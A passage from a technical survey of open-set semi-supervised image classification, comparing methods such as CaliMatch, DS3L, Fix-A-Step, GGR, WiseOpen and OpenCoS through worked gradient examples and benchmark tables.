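Wallin and colleagues set $\pi$ to its true value, but report that the choice was not critical. A developer would not know the true value but could estimate it from the hand-sorted sample. When Wallin and colleagues replaced the probabilities with an Otsu threshold, accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 25 labels per class fell from 74.11% to 70.75% and AUROC from 0.97 to 0.67, even though half of the pool belonged to unseen classes. Early in training, the scores of seen-class and unseen-class images overlapped, and the threshold let through too many unseen-class images.

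### Why detection is hardest where it is most needed

The same paper compares complete methods on several datasets. The table gives AUROC at the end of training, with energy as the score for the first two methods.

| Seen and unseen classes | Labels per class | Labels alone | FixMatch | MTCF | OpenMatch | ProSub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
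| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 100 and 100 | 50 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Having few labels makes an unlabelled pool more valuable but its examples harder to score. For the network trained on labels alone, AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.62 with 100 labels per class and 0.74 with 400. A network trained on few images of dogs cannot easily distinguish an unusual dog from something else. ProSub was less affected, and its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.97 with 25 labels per class and 0.98 with 100. These results do not show how well the detectors would work with the four or five labels per class common in other experiments.

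Training on the pool can also make the classifier overconfident about the pool's unseen classes. On CIFAR-100 with 25 labels per class, FixMatch raised closed-set accuracy from the labelled-only baseline's 34.62% to 71.95%. However, its AUROC for separating seen from unseen classes was 0.46, which is worse than chance and below the baseline's 0.61.

The third difficulty is similarity between seen and unseen classes. In Tiny ImageNet, both come from the same broad collection of objects and animals, and even ProSub reached only 0.72. The number of classes, the labels and the network also differ between the rows, so similarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, perfect separation of photographs from noise is little evidence that a detector can tell foxes from dogs.

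These difficulties occur together in the animal crawl. Its search terms tend to return images that resemble the seen classes, and the few dozen labelled photographs per class show only some of the ways those animals can look.

### CaliMatch: correcting overconfidence

CaliMatch starts from OpenMatch and tries to make the classifier's and detector's probabilities match how often each is right. It groups labelled validation images by confidence and measures accuracy in each group. Suppose the classifier gives a labelled image of a dog a confidence of 0.97, but is right on only 80% of the validation images in that group. With three classes, the image's training target changes from (1, 0, 0) to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The detector gets a similar correction. Both also learn a *temperature*, which divides the logits and makes the probabilities less extreme when it is above 1.

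The membership score combines the corrected class probabilities $p_k$ with the corrected answers $o_k$ of the class detectors:

$$s(x) = \sum_k p_k(x)\,o_k(x).$$

If an image of a fox gets class probabilities of (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) and detector outputs of (0.3, 0.1, 0.05), its score is 0.28. CaliMatch uses an image in the FixMatch loss only if this score exceeds 0.5 and the highest class probability exceeds 0.95, so it would reject the fox.

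The paper measures calibration by the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over 15 groups of predictions, weighted by group size. An ECE of zero is ideal. The paper reports detection as an F1 score instead of AUROC. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of flagged images that belong to unseen classes and $R$ is the share of unseen-class images that the detector flags. The next table gives OpenMatch's result first and CaliMatch's second, at a mismatch ratio of 60%.

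| Dataset | Labels per class | Closed-set accuracy | Classifier ECE | Detector ECE | Detector F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 50 | 95.67%, 96.56% | 0.026, 0.006 | 0.105, 0.036 | 0.858, 0.889 |
| CIFAR-10 | 400 | 86.19%, 87.62% | 0.115, 0.029 | 0.126, 0.064 | 0.881, 0.883 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 65.65%, 68.56% | 0.256, 0.025 | 0.338, 0.114 | 0.696, 0.687 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100 | 44.02%, 44.66% | 0.413, 0.233 | 0.396, 0.238 | 0.688, 0.691 |

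CaliMatch improved calibration everywhere and raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.9 points. On ImageNet with 500 seen classes and 150 labels for each, it reached 63.04% accuracy, 1.24 points above OpenMatch and 6.34 above the labelled-only baseline. Most of the benefit on CIFAR-10 came from correcting the classifier, since accuracy was still 87.57% without the detector's correction.

Detection hardly changed on three of the four datasets. The F1 scores on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are also close to a trivial baseline. Half of the test images there belong to unseen classes, so flagging every image as unseen would give $P = 0.5$, $R = 1$ and an F1 of 0.667. OpenMatch and CaliMatch were at most 0.03 above that. A better threshold might reveal more separation, but these results do not demonstrate it. Calibration can make a score reflect uncertainty more accurately without making it better at separating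 seen from unseen classes.

The correction also depends on having enough labelled validation images. Dividing 30 images into 15 groups leaves two per group on average, which is far too few to estimate accuracy. The training targets contain no unseen classes either, so what the method learns about confidence on dogs and cats has to carry over to foxes. The lower detector ECE on mixed test sets suggests that some of it does.

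Yuan and colleagues use a different kind of classifier, which returns an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of the $K$ seen classes, and compare their method's pseudo-label accuracy with CaliMatch's at 4, 10 and 25 labels per class. The classifier's uncertainty is

$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_k (e_k+1)}.$$

With three classes, the uncertainty $u$ is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.1 when there are 27 units of evidence for "dog" and none for the others. Like energy, $u$ keeps an overall level that class probabilities discard. A fox that shares enough features with the labelled dogs can still accumulate evidence for "dog". Training moves high-uncertainty images towards a separate region of the feature space. The experiments also used pools with unequal numbers of images per class, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the new score.

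## Discarding, down-weighting and correcting updates

Once every unlabelled photograph has a membership score, the developer has to decide how to treat intermediate scores such as 0.6. The simplest choice is a hard filter, which keeps every example above a cut-off and discards the rest. Other methods keep all the examples but give some less weight, or correct the update that a batch produces.

### A filter on averaged predictions

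Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning under Class Distribution Mismatch*, combined a hard filter with softer training targets. Their method is UASD, short for uncertainty-aware self-distillation, and it accumulates the network's predictions for each unlabelled image during training. A plain average over the first $t$ epochs would be

$$\bar{q}_t(x) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} p(y\mid x;\theta_s),$$

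where $\theta_s$ stands for the network's parameters at epoch $s$. An image enters the unlabelled loss only if its largest average probability exceeds a cut-off. The whole list $\bar{q}_t$ then becomes the target, instead of a single class.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.9 and the model gives a fox the probabilities (0.96, 0.03, 0.01) for dog, cat and horse in one epoch, (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) in the next and (0.50, 0.20, 0.30) in the third. The first prediction alone would pass the cut-off, but the average, (0.62, 0.24, 0.14), does not. Even if the filter let the fox through, using the average as a soft target would do little damage, because it almost matches the prediction for the strong version in the earlier FixMatch example. The gradient on the logits would be close to zero instead of −0.37 for "dog".

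Averaging helps only when the network's predictions for a fox vary between epochs. A fox that gets 0.95 for "dog" in every epoch still passes. The average is also slow to recover from early low scores. If an odd-looking cat gets 0.3 for "cat" in the first 100 epochs and 0.98 from then on, a plain average takes another 750 epochs to reach 0.9.

UASD did well in its original tests. Calderon-Ramirez and colleagues put its gain at up to 6% over earlier semi-supervised methods when the mismatch was heavy, but some of those methods may have scored below the labelled-only baseline. In the 2025 evaluation by He and colleagues, UASD's accuracy stayed close to that baseline whatever the unlabelled pool contained. A filter that rejects nearly everything would produce that result, although the study does not report how many images UASD accepted.

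A better detector of unseen classes may not solve the problem. In *Fix-A-Step*, Huang, Sidhom and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect filter by removing every vehicle image from the unlabelled pool before training several methods to classify CIFAR-10's six animals. The improvement was disappointing, and MixMatch did better with the vehicles than without them at every level of mismatch, though beyond 25% it still did no better than training on the labelled images alone.

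This experiment is a harder test for filters than a real crawl would be. Huang and colleagues followed the 2018 design, in which the pool contains only four classes at a time. When three of the four are vehicles, a perfect filter leaves about 4,100 photographs of a single animal, and when all four are vehicles, it leaves nothing. The researchers name class imbalance as one possible reason for the poor results. A filtered crawl of 100,000 photographs would probably still contain all six animals.

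### DS3L: learning the weights

Guo and colleagues use the labelled examples, rather than a preset cut-off, to determine how much each unlabelled example should count. Their method, DS3L (deep safe semi-supervised learning), uses a function $w(x;\alpha)$ that takes an image and returns a weight. Its parameters $\alpha$ are separate from the classifier's parameters $\theta$ and usually number in the hundreds rather than the millions.

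Training solves two problems, one nested inside the other. The inner problem trains the classifier with fixed weights:

$$\hat{\theta}(\alpha) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_l} L_{\text{sup}}(x,y,\theta) + \sum_{x\in D_u} w(x;\alpha)\,L_{\text{unsup}}(x,\theta).$$

The outer problem looks for the weights that give this classifier the lowest loss on the labelled examples:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \arg\min_{\alpha} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_l} L_{\text{sup}}\big(x,y,\hat{\theta}(\alpha)\big).$$

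If training with a high weight on foxes produces a classifier that fits the labelled dogs and cats badly, solving the outer problem should lower that weight. Solving it exactly would mean training a new classifier for every small change in $\alpha$, which is too slow for a deep network. DS3L therefore takes one step on each problem in turn.

1. Draw a batch of labelled images and a batch of unlabelled ones.
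2. Compute the inner loss with the current weights and update the classifier once: $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_\theta \nabla_\theta L_{\text{inner}}(\theta_t,\alpha_t)$.
3. Compute the labelled loss of the updated classifier, $L_{\text{outer}}(\theta_{t+1})$.
4. Work out how that loss depends on $\alpha$ through the update in step 2, and adjust the weighting function: $\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t - \eta_\alpha \nabla_\alpha L_{\text{outer}}(\theta_{t+1})$.

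Here $\eta_\theta$ and $\eta_\alpha$ are the two step sizes. Steps 3 and 4 need an extra forward and backward pass through both the classifier and the weighting function. Guo and colleagues estimate that training takes about three times as long in total as with an ordinary semi-supervised method.

### Why some examples gain weight

The effect of step 4 is easiest to see if every unlabelled example $i$ has its own free weight $w_i$, as in an earlier method on which DS3L builds. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the labelled loss and $g_i$ the gradient of the unlabelled loss for example $i$. The classifier's update is

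$$\theta' = \theta - \eta_\theta\Big(g_s + \sum_i w_i g_i\Big).$$

Raising $w_i$ by a small amount moves $\theta'$ in the direction $-\eta_\theta g_i$. By the chain rule, the labelled loss after the update therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{sup}}(\theta')}{\partial w_i} = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{sup}}(\theta')\cdot(-\eta_\theta g_i) \approx -\eta_\theta\,(g_s\cdot g_i).$$

The approximation holds for small steps, because the labelled gradient is then nearly the same before and after the update. Gradient descent on the weight moves against this rate:

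$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta_\alpha\,\eta_\theta\,(g_s\cdot g_i).$$

An example gains weight when its gradient is aligned with the labelled gradient and loses weight when the two are opposed. Suppose a network has two parameters, the labelled gradient is (1, 0), the step sizes are $\eta_\theta = 0.1$ and $\eta_\alpha = 1$, and three photographs all start with a weight of 0.5.

| Photograph | Gradient | Inner product with (1, 0) | New weight |
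|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with pseudo-label "dog" | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Fox with pseudo-label "dog" | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Odd-looking cat with pseudo-label "dog" | (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 | 0.45 |

The fox keeps its weight because its gradient is at right angles to the labelled one. Chen, Shao and colleagues found that unseen-class gradients are mostly close to right angles to the direction the true labels would give. If the same is true in DS3L, the method would have little signal to down-weight those examples, and the examples losing weight would mainly be misclassified photographs of seen classes. This is an inference from the formula, and nobody seems to have tested it on DS3L. In their main experiments, Guo and colleagues used a consistency loss, whose gradients may behave differently from those of pseudo-labels.

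With a weighting function in place of free weights, the update becomes

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + \eta_\alpha\,\eta_\theta \sum_i (g_s\cdot g_i)\,\nabla_\alpha w(x_i;\alpha).$$

Photographs that give the weighting function similar inputs then gain or lose weight together. This could make up for the missing signal on foxes, or it could raise the foxes' weight along with that of the dogs they resemble.

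DS3L also computes the outer loss on the same labelled images that train the classifier, so once the network has memorised them, $g_s$ and all the changes in weight are almost zero. Using held-out labelled images for the outer loss would avoid this, but a developer with a few dozen per class has few to spare.

### What DS3L achieved in 2020

Guo and colleagues tested DS3L on the six animal classes of CIFAR-10 with 2,400 labels, and on six digits of MNIST with 60 labels and 30,000 unlabelled images, averaging five runs in each setting. On both datasets, many of the semi-supervised methods they compared did worse than a baseline trained only on the labelled data once 40% of the unlabelled data came from unseen classes, while DS3L still beat the baseline when the share exceeded 60%. DS3L also beat the baseline when built on each of four consistency methods.

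These results are now dated, because the competing methods came from 2013 to 2018 and did not include FixMatch. Huang and colleagues later ran DS3L on the animal task with a smaller network, 400 labels per class and a mismatch ratio of 50%. It reached 74.7%, compared with 77.0% for MTCF and 82.3% for OpenMatch. In the same study, plain FixMatch reached 78.45% with an unlabelled pool that contained no animals. FixMatch uses much stronger image alterations than DS3L, so part of the difference between them has little to do with how each method treats unseen classes.

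Guo and colleagues also tested how well DS3L separated seen from unseen classes, compared with the highest softmax probability. They reported one minus the AUROC, and their results are converted to AUROC in the next table.

| Mismatch ratio | MNIST, highest probability | MNIST, DS3L | CIFAR-10, highest probability | CIFAR-10, DS3L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.957 | 0.983 | 0.923 | 0.956 |
| 20% | 0.952 | 0.995 | 0.920 | 0.947 |
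| 30% | 0.954 | 0.988 | 0.923 | 0.947 |
| 40% | 0.953 | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.948 |
| 50% | 0.943 | 0.977 | 0.902 | 0.935 |
| 60% | 0.927 | 0.964 | 0.850 | 0.895 |

DS3L was better in all 12 comparisons, by more than the reported spread between runs. But the simple score was surprisingly good, given that a detector trained on the labelled data alone reached only 0.768 in the OpenMatch experiments, with the same six animals and the same number of labels. Guo and colleagues used a larger network, which may explain some of the gap.

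A high AUROC does not refute the inference about foxes, because AUROC depends only on the order of the weights. In the example above, the dog's weight rose to 0.58 and the fox's stayed at 0.50, so the dog ranks higher even though the fox counts as much as before. To find out whether DS3L suppresses unseen classes, a developer would need to check the average weight of photographs known to show foxes during training, which the 3,000 hand-sorted photographs would allow.

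### Fix-A-Step: dropping an opposed update

Fix-A-Step uses the same inner product as a switch for a whole batch. If $g_u$ is the gradient of the batch's unlabelled loss, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \begin{cases} \theta - \eta\,(g_s + \lambda_u g_u) & \text{if } g_s\cdot g_u > 0,\\ \theta - \eta\, g_s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When the gradient from an unlabelled example opposes the labelled gradient, DS3L lowers that example's weight for later batches, whereas Fix-A-Step cancels the current batch's unlabelled update and keeps no record of it. Training already computes both gradients, so comparing them adds almost no computation.

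The sum over a batch can hide conflicts between individual examples. If a batch consists of the dog and the odd-looking cat from the table, their gradients add up to (0.3, 1.3). The inner product with the labelled gradient, (1, 0), is 0.3, so the rule keeps the update, including the contribution from the cat's wrong pseudo-label. Chance can also affect which updates the rule discards. When the labelled and unlabelled gradients are nearly orthogonal, a different draw of labelled images could change the sign of their inner product. If most batches were like that, the rule would discard about half of them almost at random, which would be similar to halving $\lambda_u$.

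The second part of Fix-A-Step blends each labelled image with another image, which can come from the unlabelled pool, and blends their targets in the same proportion. Suppose a blend is 80% labelled dog, with target (1, 0, 0), and 20% fox, with soft pseudo-label (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). Its target is then (0.96, 0.03, 0.01). Blending gives the network more varied training images, which should make the few labelled ones harder to memorise. It also means that $g_s$, the direction used to decide which updates to drop, depends partly on the network's own guesses as well as on human labels.

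Huang and colleagues measured the two parts separately on the six animal classes, with 400 labels per class and an unlabelled pool that contained only vehicles.

| Method | Unmodified | With the switch | With blending | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi-Model | 73.90% | 74.50% | 77.25% | 79.18% |
| Mean Teacher | 73.75% | 74.33% | 78.38% | 79.23% |
| VAT | 73.87% | 75.35% | 77.87% | 78.52% |
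| Pseudo-labelling | 75.45% | 75.92% | 77.88% | 78.72% |
| FixMatch | 78.45% | 79.73% | 81.53% | 82.73% |

Most of the improvement came from blending. The switch added between 0.5 and 1.5 points on its own and between 0.7 and 1.9 points when added to blending. As with MixMatch in the 2025 evaluation, these figures do not separate the benefit of the unseen-class images from the benefit of blending.

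At a mismatch of 50%, Fix-A-Step with FixMatch reached 85.4%, ahead of OpenMatch's 82.3%. With Mean Teacher as the base, Fix-A-Step reached 81.08% in 22 hours, while OpenMatch reached 79.62% in 47 hours. This second OpenMatch score is nearly three points below the paper's other figure for the same task, so a difference of a point or two between methods means little here. Fix-A-Step also lost 15.3 points in the 2025 evaluation, so the switch does not reliably prevent harm.

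### A test on heart ultrasound

Most experiments in this field create the mismatch by hiding labels in a benchmark. Huang and colleagues also used an unsorted pool of heart ultrasound images. A routine scan produces dozens of images from at least nine standard angles, called views, and the files do not record which view each image shows, so doctors have to search for the one they need.

The classifier had to recognise four of the views. It trained on labelled images from 56 scans and on 353,500 unlabelled images from 5,486 scans, all collected in Boston. The unlabelled images should therefore include several views that have no labelled examples, but the mismatch ratio is unknown. The two sets also differed in their patients. About half of the labelled patients had severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, compared with under 10% of the general population. In severe cases, the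 valve looks thicker in two of the four views.

Fix-A-Step improved all three methods that Huang and colleagues tried (Pi-Model, VAT and FixMatch) and put each clearly above the labelled-only baseline on new scans from Boston. It was also more accurate than OpenMatch and two to three times as fast. The gains over standard training also held on images from 17 British hospitals and one French hospital, although the results there varied more between the three training splits.

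This is better evidence for a hospital than any CIFAR-10 result, but it concerns only the first harm. Every test image from the British and French hospitals showed one of the labelled views. Routine scans also contain other views, so a classifier in a clinic would receive those too, and Fix-A-Step gives it no way to answer "none of the four".

### GGR: removing only the opposed part

Dropping an update loses whatever was useful in it. Geometric Gradient Rectification (GGR), which Chen, Shao and colleagues introduced in June 2026, keeps as much of the unlabelled gradient as it can without opposing the labelled one. It replaces $g_u$ with

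$$\tilde{g}_u = g_u - \frac{g_u\cdot g_s}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}\,g_s \qquad \text{if } g_u\cdot g_s < 0,$$

and leaves $g_u$ alone otherwise. Geometrically, this is a projection. Among all gradients whose inner product with $g_s$ is at least zero, $\tilde{g}_u$ is the closest to the original.

Take a labelled gradient of (1, 0) and an unlabelled gradient of (−0.5, 1), the one the odd-looking cat produced.

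1. The inner product is $-0.5\times 1 + 1\times 0 = -0.5$, so the gradients conflict.
2. The squared length of the labelled gradient is 1, so the part to remove is $-0.5\times(1, 0) = (-0.5, 0)$.
3. The corrected gradient is $(-0.5, 1) - (-0.5, 0) = (0, 1)$.

The table below compares the three ways of handling this batch when $\lambda_u = 1$. The last column is the inner product of the total gradient and the labelled gradient, which measures how fast a small step reduces the labelled loss.

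| Rule | Unlabelled gradient used | Total gradient | Progress on the labelled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | (−0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 |
| Fix-A-Step's switch | None | (1, 0) | 1 |
| GGR | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |

GGR reduces the labelled loss as much as dropping the update does, but it also changes the second parameter. Whether this helps depends on the example. With the odd-looking cat, the network may learn something about fur, or it may wrongly learn that this cat is a dog. The fox's gradient was already (0, 1), so GGR leaves it unchanged and does not stop the network from growing more confident that foxes are dogs.

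The formula depends only on the direction of the labelled gradient. If $g_s$ were (0.001, 0), the corrected gradient would still be (0, 1). When the network has almost memorised its labelled images, DS3L's weights stop changing, but GGR keeps making full-sized corrections in a direction that may be mostly noise. Chen, Shao and colleagues acknowledge that a noisy labelled gradient can make the correction unstable. They offer two variants that use up to 50 recent labelled gradients as the reference instead of only the latest.

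They added GGR to three existing methods, OpenMatch, IOMatch and DAC (from *Diversify and Conquer*). They used the same 11 settings as in their comparison of existing methods, with three seeds for each. The table compares the gains in closed-set accuracy with the standard deviations reported for each method with and without GGR.

| Base method | Average gain | Largest gain | Settings where the gain exceeds both standard deviations |
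|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMatch | 0.5 points | 1.54 points | 0 of 11 |
| IOMatch | 0.7 points | 2.00 points | 2 of 11 |
| DAC | 0.6 points | 1.68 points | 1 of 11 |

Accuracy rose in all 33 comparisons, which would be unlikely if GGR had no effect, but most of the gains are smaller than the spread between runs. The runs with and without GGR used the same data splits, so the per-seed differences might show a steadier gain, but the paper does not report them. Open-set balanced accuracy rose by up to 1.83 points on CIFAR and fell in two of the 18 settings. The largest change was on ImageNet-30 with 5% of the labels, where OpenMatch improved from 61.51% to 68.15%.

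GGR had larger gains, up to 3.65 points, in the experiment that tested discarding whole conflicting batches. That experiment also included PCGrad, a method from multi-task learning that corrects both gradients. In the two-parameter example, PCGrad would reduce progress on the labelled loss from 1 to 0.8, because it also changes the labelled gradient. In the experiment, it lowered closed-set accuracy in four of the eight comparisons. These results and the earlier one on discarding batches need caution because they probably come from single runs. On the CIFAR-100 task with 20 seen classes, every accuracy is a multiple of 0.05, as one run on 2,000 test images would give. Averages over three seeds would usually fall between these multiples.

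GGR adds little training time or memory. With DAC, it raised the time per update from 220 to 244 milliseconds (11%) and memory use by about 4%. A developer who already has a working method could reasonably try it, but the choice of base method affects accuracy far more. With five labels per class on CIFAR-10, GGR raised OpenMatch's accuracy from 47.26% to 47.38%, while IOMatch without GGR reached 89.87%.

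### WiseOpen: distance between gradients

WiseOpen, the method of Yang and colleagues, goes back to selecting examples, but it uses their gradients instead of a membership score. It averages the gradient over the whole labelled set to get $\bar{g}$, then keeps an unlabelled example only if its own gradient lies close enough:

$$\lVert g_i - \bar{g}\rVert < \sqrt{\rho}.$$

The paper calls the squared distance the gradient variance. Expanding it shows how this rule differs from the others:

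$$\lVert g_i - \bar{g}\rVert^2 = \lVert g_i\rVert^2 - 2\,(g_i\cdot\bar{g}) + \lVert\bar{g}\rVert^2.$$

The squared distance still depends on the inner product, but it also depends on the length of the example's gradient. With $\bar{g} = (1, 0)$, the squared distances are 0.13 for the dog, 2 for the fox and 3.25 for the odd-looking cat. WiseOpen can therefore reject a fox that a method using only the inner product would ignore.

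However, a fox that the network already labels "dog" with great confidence produces a very small gradient. If that gradient is (0, 0.1), its squared distance is only 1.01, so the filter may accept it. A correctly labelled photograph that the network has not yet learned could have a large aligned gradient such as (3, 0), with a squared distance of 4, and be rejected. The rule therefore tends to favour examples that no longer change the network much.

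The threshold $\rho$ is set either by Otsu's method or so that a fixed number of examples with the largest distances are discarded. In the experiments, that number was between 1% and 25% of the pool. With CIFAR-10 and 100 labels per class, the pool had 49,100 images, including 20,000 from unseen classes. The fixed rule discarded 2,455 images when added to OpenMatch, so at least 87% of the unseen-class images remained. WiseOpen is therefore better understood as a way to remove the most disruptive examples than as a filter for unseen classes.

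Computing a gradient for every unlabelled image in every epoch lengthened OpenMatch's training on CIFAR-100 from 11 hours to 43, so Yang and colleagues tested two faster variants. Repeating the selection only every tenth epoch cut training to just under 14 hours, and selecting by low loss instead of gradient distance cut it to just under 12. The next table gives the average change in closed-set accuracy over the faster variants, with 50 labels per class and 60% of the classes seen.

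| Base method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | +0.94 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| FreeMatch | +0.47 | +0.22 | +0.46 |
| MTCF | +2.98 | +0.36 | +0.21 |
| OpenMatch | +1.34 | +1.01 | +1.94 |
| IOMatch | +0.11 | +0.47 | +0.54 |

As with GGR, most of the gains are small, and many are within the spread between runs. The clearest gain is for OpenMatch on Tiny ImageNet, where all four low-compute variants improved on the baseline of 47.33% and the best reached 49.75%. When Yang and colleagues made 70% of the CIFAR-100 classes unseen, the average gain disappeared for both methods they tested.

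Selection did little to reduce the second harm. On CIFAR-10 with 50 labels per class, FixMatch's AUROC for separating seen from unseen classes was 0.38, compared with 0.56 for the labelled-only baseline, and selection raised it to only 0.39. The images that survived selection help explain why. Deer were a seen class here and horses were unseen. After selection, slightly more unseen-class images had the pseudo-label "deer", and almost all of them showed horses. Yang and colleagues suggest that these images may help the network tell deer from the other seen classes. However, training on them would also teach the classifier to label horses as deer.

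### Choosing parameters instead of examples

A conflict may affect some parts of the network more than others, so a method can also restrict which parameters the unlabelled loss changes. A simple rule would compare the two gradients one parameter at a time and set the unlabelled gradient to zero wherever the signs differ. For a labelled gradient of (1, 1) and an unlabelled gradient of (−1, 2), the inner product is 1, so Fix-A-Step and GGR would both leave the unlabelled gradient unchanged, while the parameter-level rule would change it to (0, 2). One GGR variant works similarly, but compares the gradients along directions built from recent labelled gradients instead of along single parameters.

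By default, GGR corrects the backbone (the layers that compute features) but not the output layers. Chen, Shao and colleagues compared this with other choices of layers on CIFAR-10 with five labels per class.

| Part corrected | DAC | IOMatch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.69% | 89.87% |
| Backbone | 87.63% | 91.87% |
| Output layers | 90.38% | 90.34% |
| Both | 88.47% | 89.56% |

The best part of the network to correct differed between the two methods, and correcting the whole network left IOMatch slightly less accurate than no correction. Correcting the output layers helped DAC most, possibly because DAC has several output branches that contribute to the unlabelled loss. Its accuracy was 2.75 points higher than when the backbone was corrected, a larger difference than GGR's gain in any of the main comparisons, but DAC's uncorrected accuracy varied by 3.74 points between seeds. Choosing which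 part to correct therefore requires validation labels, and a developer with five labels per class has almost none to spare.

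## Learning from unseen-class examples instead of removing them

Filters and gradient corrections are meant to limit how much an unseen-class example, such as a photograph of a fox, affects the network. But the photograph also shows fur, ears and legs, and the developer has only a few dozen labelled photographs per class from which the network can learn to recognise these features. Several methods therefore train the network on the fox photograph without labelling it as a dog.

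### How a fox can improve the features

In the earlier FixMatch example, the strong version of the fox had probabilities of (0.63, 0.23, 0.14) and the pseudo-label "dog". With $w_k$ for the last layer's weights for class $k$, the gradient on the fox's features $h$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h} = \sum_k (p_k-\hat{q}_k)\,w_k = -0.37\,w_{\text{dog}} + 0.23\,w_{\text{cat}} + 0.14\,w_{\text{horse}}.$$

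The update moves the fox's features towards the dog weights and away from the other two. This is useful for a real dog, but for a fox it erases the differences between foxes and dogs.

A loss that uses only the features, not the class weights, has no such effect. For example, it can penalise changes in the features when the colours of a picture change, which is appropriate for both foxes and dogs. If the network learns from foxes to detect ears in poor light, it can also detect cats' ears in poor light, because all the classes share the same feature layers. This transfer isn't guaranteed, since features that describe trucks may do little to separate cats from dogs.

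Another option is to use a mixture of seen classes as the target. In *Knowledge Distillation Meets Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) treat the seen classes as a basis, in the linear-algebra sense, and approximate any unseen class by a combination of them. A gazelle might be 70% deer, 20% horse and 10% dog. They train a student network to match a teacher's outputs on arbitrary unlabelled images. In their experiments, this worked better than detecting and removing unseen classes, and adding a detector helped very little. The approximation is poor for an unseen class that doesn't resemble the seen ones, such as pizza when the seen classes are animals. And if the teacher gives a fox 0.97 for "dog", the target is almost the same as a pseudo-label.

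### OpenCoS: features first, then soft labels

OpenCoS, the method of Park and colleagues, learns features from the labelled images and the whole unlabelled pool before it uses any labels.

1. A contrastive method called SimCLR makes two altered versions of every image in a batch. For a version $q$ with partner $q^+$, the loss is
$$\ell_q = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(q,q^+)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{i\neq q}\exp\big(\cos(q,i)/\tau\big)},$$
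where $\cos$ is the cosine between two feature lists and $\tau$ is a temperature. The loss is low when the two versions of a fox have similar features and every other image has different ones.
2. The method averages the features of the labelled images in each class and computes the cosine between each unlabelled image and each average. An image counts as unseen if its highest cosine is more than two standard deviations below the mean for the labelled images.
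3. The likely seen-class images go to an ordinary semi-supervised method. The most confident of them also join the labelled set with their pseudo-labels.
4. Each likely unseen-class image gets a soft label, in which class $c$ has the share
$$q_c(x) = \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}_c(x)/0.1\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\text{sim}_j(x)/0.1\big)},$$
where $\text{sim}_c(x)$ is the cosine with the average for class $c$. The cross-entropy between this label and the network's prediction enters the total loss with a weight of 0.5.

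A fox with cosines of 0.5 for dog, 0.4 for cat and 0.2 for horse gets a soft label of (0.705, 0.260, 0.035). Because the formula divides the cosines by 0.1, small differences between them change the label a lot. If the cosine for cat were also 0.2, the label would be 91% dog, which is nearly the pseudo-label that the method is meant to avoid.

Park and colleagues tested OpenCoS with four labels per class and 50,000 training images. Unseen classes made up 40% of the images in the first row below and 80% in the others. Every method started from SimCLR features.

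| Seen and unseen classes | Labels alone | FixMatch | OpenCoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles | 67.29% | 34.94% | 81.29% |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 42.16% | 32.70% | 66.42% |
| CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet | 54.26% | 35.99% | 69.38% |
| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 18.99% | 23.56% | 30.29% |
| CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet | 29.57% | 30.70% | 36.79% |

OpenCoS was 7 to 24 points better than training on the labels alone, but part of that gain comes from a weak baseline. With four labels per class, retraining the whole network can damage its features. When Park and colleagues froze the network and trained only a last layer on the labels, the baseline in the second row rose to 56.89%, which cut the gain there from 24 points to under 10.

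The comparison with FixMatch has a similar problem. FixMatch's accuracy on the animals is the median of its last five checkpoints, and its best checkpoint reached 75.83%. The network evidently learned the task and then got worse at it, and a developer with 24 labelled photographs could easily miss this. OpenCoS's best checkpoint was only half a point above its median. OpenCoS also builds on ReMixMatch in these experiments, so the table does not show the effect of adding OpenCoS to FixMatch.

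Park and colleagues made a fairer comparison on ImageNet by adding OpenCoS to FixMatch itself. They created nine tasks, such as telling 21 kinds of bird apart with 25 labels per kind, and used images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the unlabelled pool. In the bird task, about 98% of the classes in the pool were therefore unseen. Averaged over the nine tasks, accuracy rose modestly despite the unseen classes, from 60.2% with labels alone to 62.1% with FixMatch and 65.4% with FixMatch plus OpenCoS.

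Most of OpenCoS's advantage over ReMixMatch, its base method, comes from removing the images its detector flags as unseen-class. In the SVHN task, with one fixed set of labels, ReMixMatch reached 22.53%. Excluding the flagged images raised this to 50.87%, and putting them back with soft labels raised it to 55.25%. All these runs used the flagged images in pretraining, so the figures understate what those images contributed.

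### SeFOSS: a feature loss throughout training

SeFOSS, which Wallin and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies a self-supervised loss to every unlabelled image throughout training. Let $z_i$ be the features of the weakly altered image, $v_i$ those of the strongly altered one, and $P$ a matrix that the network learns. The loss is the negative average cosine,

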